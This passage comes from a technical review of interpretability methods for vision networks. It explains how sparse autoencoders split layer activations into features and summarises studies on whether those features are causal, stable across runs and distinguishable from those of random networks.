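DUNE removed the target more often than the SAE and kept slightly fewer of the other objects. Nearly half of the other objects disappeared from the descriptions, so the chosen subunits affected much more than the target. Bağcı and colleagues did not repeat this test with a random split, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the original units comes from having smaller pieces to change.

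DUNE currently covers only linear layers and convolutions with 1 × 1 filters. That includes many layers in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, but not the larger filters of AlexNet and VGG, the networks in which Zhang and colleagues first described the problem. The same arithmetic should work for larger filters, since they also add up weighted inputs. But each input channel would contribute through several weights, one for each position the filter covers, so the method would need a rule for whether to keep those weights together or divide them separately.

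## Sparse autoencoders as an alternative to reading filters

Splitting a filter into subunits still takes the filter as the unit of analysis. If the network spreads a concept over many filters, none of them may show it clearly, even after splitting. Some researchers therefore look for directions in the layer's activation space instead of studying individual filters. If a layer stores more features than it has channels, choosing new axes can't give each feature its own direction. This requires more directions than channels, with only a few active at any position.

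A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list. It is a small separate network that trains without labels on the activations of a finished network, whose weights stay fixed.

### From two channels to three features

Let *x* be the activations at one position, one number per channel. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this form of SAE:

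$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activations into a longer list of feature activations, many of which ReLU sets to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each feature's direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) by its activation and adds up the results to approximate *x*. The two *b* terms are offsets. Training lowers the loss

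$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total feature activation, which pushes the SAE to use few features. Most SAEs keep every direction at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction.

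In an invented example, a layer has two channels and its SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0) for cats, (0, 1) for cars and (0.6, 0.8) for dogs.

| In view | Channels | Cat feature | Car feature | Dog feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0, 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog | 3, 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An encoder with these weights produces the table:

- cat: ReLU(first − 3/4 × second)
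- car: ReLU(second − 4/3 × first)
- dog: ReLU(2.5 × first + 2.5 × second − 12.5)

Each feature responds to one kind of object, although each channel responds to two. A cat feature at 3 and a car feature at 4 would reconstruct the dog's channel activations of 3 and 4 just as well as the dog feature does. But those two features have a total activation of 7, while the dog feature alone needs only 5, so using the dog feature gives a smaller penalty.

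The same penalty favours a wrong description when a cat sits beside a car and both channels read 5. The correct description, 5 units of each, has a penalty of 10. A description with 6.25 units of dog and 1.25 of cat fits equally well and has a penalty of 7.5. SAEs therefore work best when features that share channels rarely occur together, which is also when superposition is useful to a network.

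*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also notes that if two features always occur together in the activations, no method that aims only at reconstruction can reliably separate them without additional assumptions. An SAE for a convolutional layer may still be able to separate cats' heads from their legs, even if most photographs show both, because it reads one position at a time and the two parts lie in different places.

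### Curves that no single filter detected

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied SAEs to five early layers of the network that contains the cat-and-car filter. Each SAE had two to eight times as many features as the layer had channels. Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training photograph, favouring those with large activations because most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small ones.

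The main result concerns curve detectors, probably the best-understood filters in InceptionV1. Each responds to curves of a particular orientation, but together they leave some orientations uncovered. Gorton measured how filters and SAE features responded to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known filters, and others responded to the missing orientations. The layer already encoded those curves, but only in combinations of filters, so labeling filters one at a time would have missed them.

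The filled gaps do not prove that the network has a fixed set of extra curve detectors. Orientation is continuous, so ten or twenty directions could cover the same range of curves, and a larger SAE might divide that range more finely.

Gorton's SAEs also split some mixed filters. Filter 44 in layer conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise, contributed to separate features for brightness gradients of various orientations, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. Another filter detected boundaries and responded most strongly to those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

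Filter 359 in layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. Of the three SAE features with the largest weights on it, two each detected one orientation and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher λ. As λ rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened. This fits the suspicion, but it also means the number of meanings an SAE finds in a filter depends on λ, which the researcher chooses, and a cleaner result is not in itself evidence that the higher λ is right.

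Gorton looked at photographs from ten activation ranges between zero and each feature's maximum, unlike studies that show only a filter's strongest activations. However, Gorton calls the work "a very early report" and gives examples rather than a count of how many features are readable. All five layers studied are low in the network, while Zhang's complaint is about high layers.

InceptionV1 has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. For the two highest of the five layers, Gorton trained the SAEs on only one branch, expecting each feature to stay within a branch. A later SAE for all of mixed3b contradicted this. The share of a feature's positive weight on the 5 × 5 branch ranged from almost nothing to about 80%. The curve features were among the most concentrated, but an SAE for one branch will miss features spread over several. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1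 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and reports examples of superposition across layers.

### Changing a feature and watching the answer

An SAE feature has a direction in the layer, so researchers can change the feature and see whether the network's answer changes. Stevens and colleagues did this with two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, using SAEs with 24,576 features. They encode the activations, record the reconstruction error, change one or more features, decode the result and add the error back. If *f′* is the changed list of features, the new activations are

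$$x'=x+W_{\text{dec}}\big(f'(x)-f(x)\big)$$

Because the reconstruction error is added back, lowering one feature by 3 moves the activations 3 units against that feature's direction and changes nothing else. An imperfect reconstruction therefore cannot cause the change in the answer.

In one test, a classifier used CLIP's activations to identify a bird as a blue jay. Stevens and colleagues selected the bird's wing and found a feature that other images of blue feathers also activated strongly. When they suppressed this feature, the classifier's answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another test, they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2 at every position. A model that labels each part of the image then labeled the sandy areas "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels elsewhere hardly changed.

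These tests show that the features affect the output, which pictures of top activations cannot show. They are less conclusive about what the features mean, since a feature for anything blue would also explain the nutcracker. Most of the evidence consists of chosen examples, so it does not show how often such an intervention succeeds.

Stevens and colleagues also used SAEs to compare the two networks. CLIP had a feature for Brazil that responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the national flag and a pavement pattern from Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most strongly showed lamps. Stevens and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training on captions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025)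 matched SAE features to people's brain responses when the network and the people saw the same photographs.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) tested SAE features in a ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that classified aircraft into 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma chose eight features that looked readable, such as ones for landing gear and fuselage windows, and took the 50 image patches that activated each one most. The table compares blurring the image around those patches with suppressing the feature inside the network.

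| Change | Drop in the correct class's score | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's patch and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at every position | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at every position | 0.000 | 0% |

The features mark regions that matter, but none of the eight is decisive alone. Sharma suggests that the network spreads its evidence across several features and positions. Blurring also removes everything else in up to nine of the image's 49 patches, so it tests the region rather than the feature. The random features are a weak control because a randomly chosen one is probably already inactive.

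None of Sharma's eight features had a single clear meaning. The one for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and the 50 patches that activated it most strongly all came from images of Boeing 737s.

### The same data, different features

If SAE features were the network's true units, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their features one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

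Two SAEs trained on the small model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the others.

Features that appeared in more runs were easier to describe on average, but some that appeared in fewer runs were also readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the feature matched with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss readable features that would appear in another run. This weakens the claim that DINOv2 has no feature for Brazil, because a second SAE might contain one.

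Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of words). With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference. But for one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference with 5 million tokens, and 29% did with 50 million. They also prove that more data will make the features agree if several conditions hold. One condition is that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order, and nobody knows whether that is true of a real network.

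### Readable features from random networks

An SAE can produce readable features from an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of language models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model described each feature from examples and was scored on how well it could use the description to identify where the feature was active in other text. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores were close to those for trained networks. The scores fell nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues instead gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared.

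A likely reason is that text is already sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Photographs also have structure, such as colour, which may be why even an untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance in the two-choice tests. A readable feature may therefore reflect a regularity in the data rather than something the network learned.

Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while the random models' features kept responding to only one or a few. The smaller random models also scored clearly below the trained ones. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAE features of trained networks are meaningless, but they recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline, which neither Gorton nor Sharma did.

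### What the reconstruction leaves out

The sparsity penalty makes an SAE underestimate even features that it detects correctly. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 has a true activation of *a*, and no other feature is active. If the SAE reads it as *f*, the loss is

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

which is lowest at *f* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if *a* is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 1, the best reading of 5 is 4.5, and the best reading of 0.4 is 0. The penalty thus discards weak activations, the part of the feature map that Zhang and colleagues accused other methods of ignoring.

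A simple encoder can lose more information than the penalty requires. In the invented layer, a faint dog might produce activations of 1.5 and 2, which lie exactly in the dog direction, but all three features would be zero. The encoder needs the offset of −12.5 to respond to strong dogs while ignoring cats and cars, and that offset also keeps the dog feature at zero for faint dogs.

TopK SAEs avoid the shrinking by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *K* largest feature activations at each position, but they discard the smaller ones. An SAE with the penalty can still reconstruct a layer closely, and Sharma's explained 99.78% of the variance in the activations. In the comparison with DUNE, however, replacing a layer with its reconstruction lowered accuracy by one to three points for some SAEs. Stevens and colleagues add the reconstruction error back, which preserves the network's output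 but leaves that part of the layer unexplained.

### Measures that do not agree

Researchers often judge vision SAEs by how well they reconstruct a layer or how sparse they are, and neither shows whether people can understand the features. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore adapted the automatic scoring used for language models. The difficulty is that a language model can read the words that activate a feature but not a list of image activations. Their method translates the image into text:

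1. Divide each photograph into a grid of 4 × 4 cells and have a captioning model describe every cell.
2. Give a language model the captions from five photographs that strongly activate a feature, with the feature's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. Ask it for the visual concept that explains the high values.
4. Give it that explanation and the captions of ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random, and ask it to predict the activation in each cell.
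5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This correlation is the feature's autointerpretability score. For one SAE, the score averaged 0.35 across features and dropped to −0.01 when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions.

They checked the score against human judgement with 21 participants, 16 of whom gave usable descriptions. Each participant studied two features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted activations on a three-level scale. The language model scored 0.66 and 0.88 on these features, and the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 photographs, the model's and participants' scores correlated at 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This suggests that people and the model find similar photographs difficult. It is weak evidence of whether they would rank features in the same order, since there were only two and both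 were easy to name.

The main experiment covered all 27 combinations of three SAE types, three vision transformers and three datasets. The table shows the results for DINOv2 on photographs of birds. The Matching Pursuit SAE repeatedly picks the direction that fits best and subtracts it, here 100 times.

| SAE | Features active | Reconstruction (*R*²) | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
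| Standard ReLU | 50% | 0.971 | 0.050 | 0.349 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.960 | 0.022 | 0.162 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.8% | 0.986 | 0.009 | 0.348 |

Reconstruction was good in every case, with an *R*² of at least 0.89, but the average autointerpretability score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the common measures correlate neither with one another nor with the new score. This is slightly too strong, because three pairs of measures exceeded the paper's threshold of 0.6 for a high correlation. As expected, SAEs with more active features had directions further from any real activation. But sparser SAEs also had more near-duplicate directions, although in the theory behind SAEs, features should be both sparse and clearly different in direction. The third strong correlation, between near-duplicates and distance from real activations, also had the opposite sign from the one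 expected.

The finding that the autointerpretability score did not correlate strongly with any other measure still stands, but the SAEs were unusual. The standard type was barely sparse, with about 6,000 active features at each position to describe only 384 numbers from DINOv2. Sparsity also barely varied within each SAE type, so any correlation with sparsity is effectively a comparison of three types.

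The monosemanticity score has a more basic problem. It averages the similarity of every pair of photographs, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature, but the formula Chiaburu and colleagues give doesn't divide by the total weight. If a feature were fully active on 100 identical photographs out of 10,000 and inactive on the rest, it would score about 0.0001, even though it responds to only one image. Their results are consistent with this, since the SAE with the most active features scored highest and the one with the fewest scored lowest for all nine pairings of network and dataset. Pooling the 27 results obscures this pattern because scores also differ widely between networks and datasets.

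A low autointerpretability score can also come from the captions, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. A caption may leave out the detail that activates a feature, and a fixed grid can cut an object in two. SAE features still scored higher than DINOv2's raw units, with 0.35 against 0.28 in the final layer.

### Replies and more stable designs

The instability matters less if the features that change between runs have little effect. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. The average was about 75%. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. This is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's lower figure, because they used larger SAEs and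 also required the encoder weights to match.

Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones and more often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. To allow for the difference in frequency, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

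The unstable features differed individually between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the layer's activations, so they were not just noise. One would expect this if a concept needs several dimensions, because many sets of directions can describe the same region equally well. Curve orientation could be such a concept, in which case two SAEs for InceptionV1 might place their curve features at different orientations and still represent the same curves.

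Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as "a pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the network uses. On that view, researchers can use an SAE to form hypotheses and test them by intervening on the network, even if another SAE would have divided the layer differently.

Several newer designs aim to make the division into features more repeatable. Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to examples from the data, which keeps it close to activations that occur in practice. Other designs combine several SAEs, give groups of features a target frequency, or order the features so that the first few must give a rough reconstruction on their own. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with the sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, so the activation function matters too.

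Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE from their existing runs. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the result. It reconstructed the layer almost as well as an ordinary SAE, but the extra training made some features less stable again, which suggests that unstable directions can help with reconstruction. Selecting for stability also cannot rule out features that come from the data alone, because SAEs trained on a random network might agree with one another.
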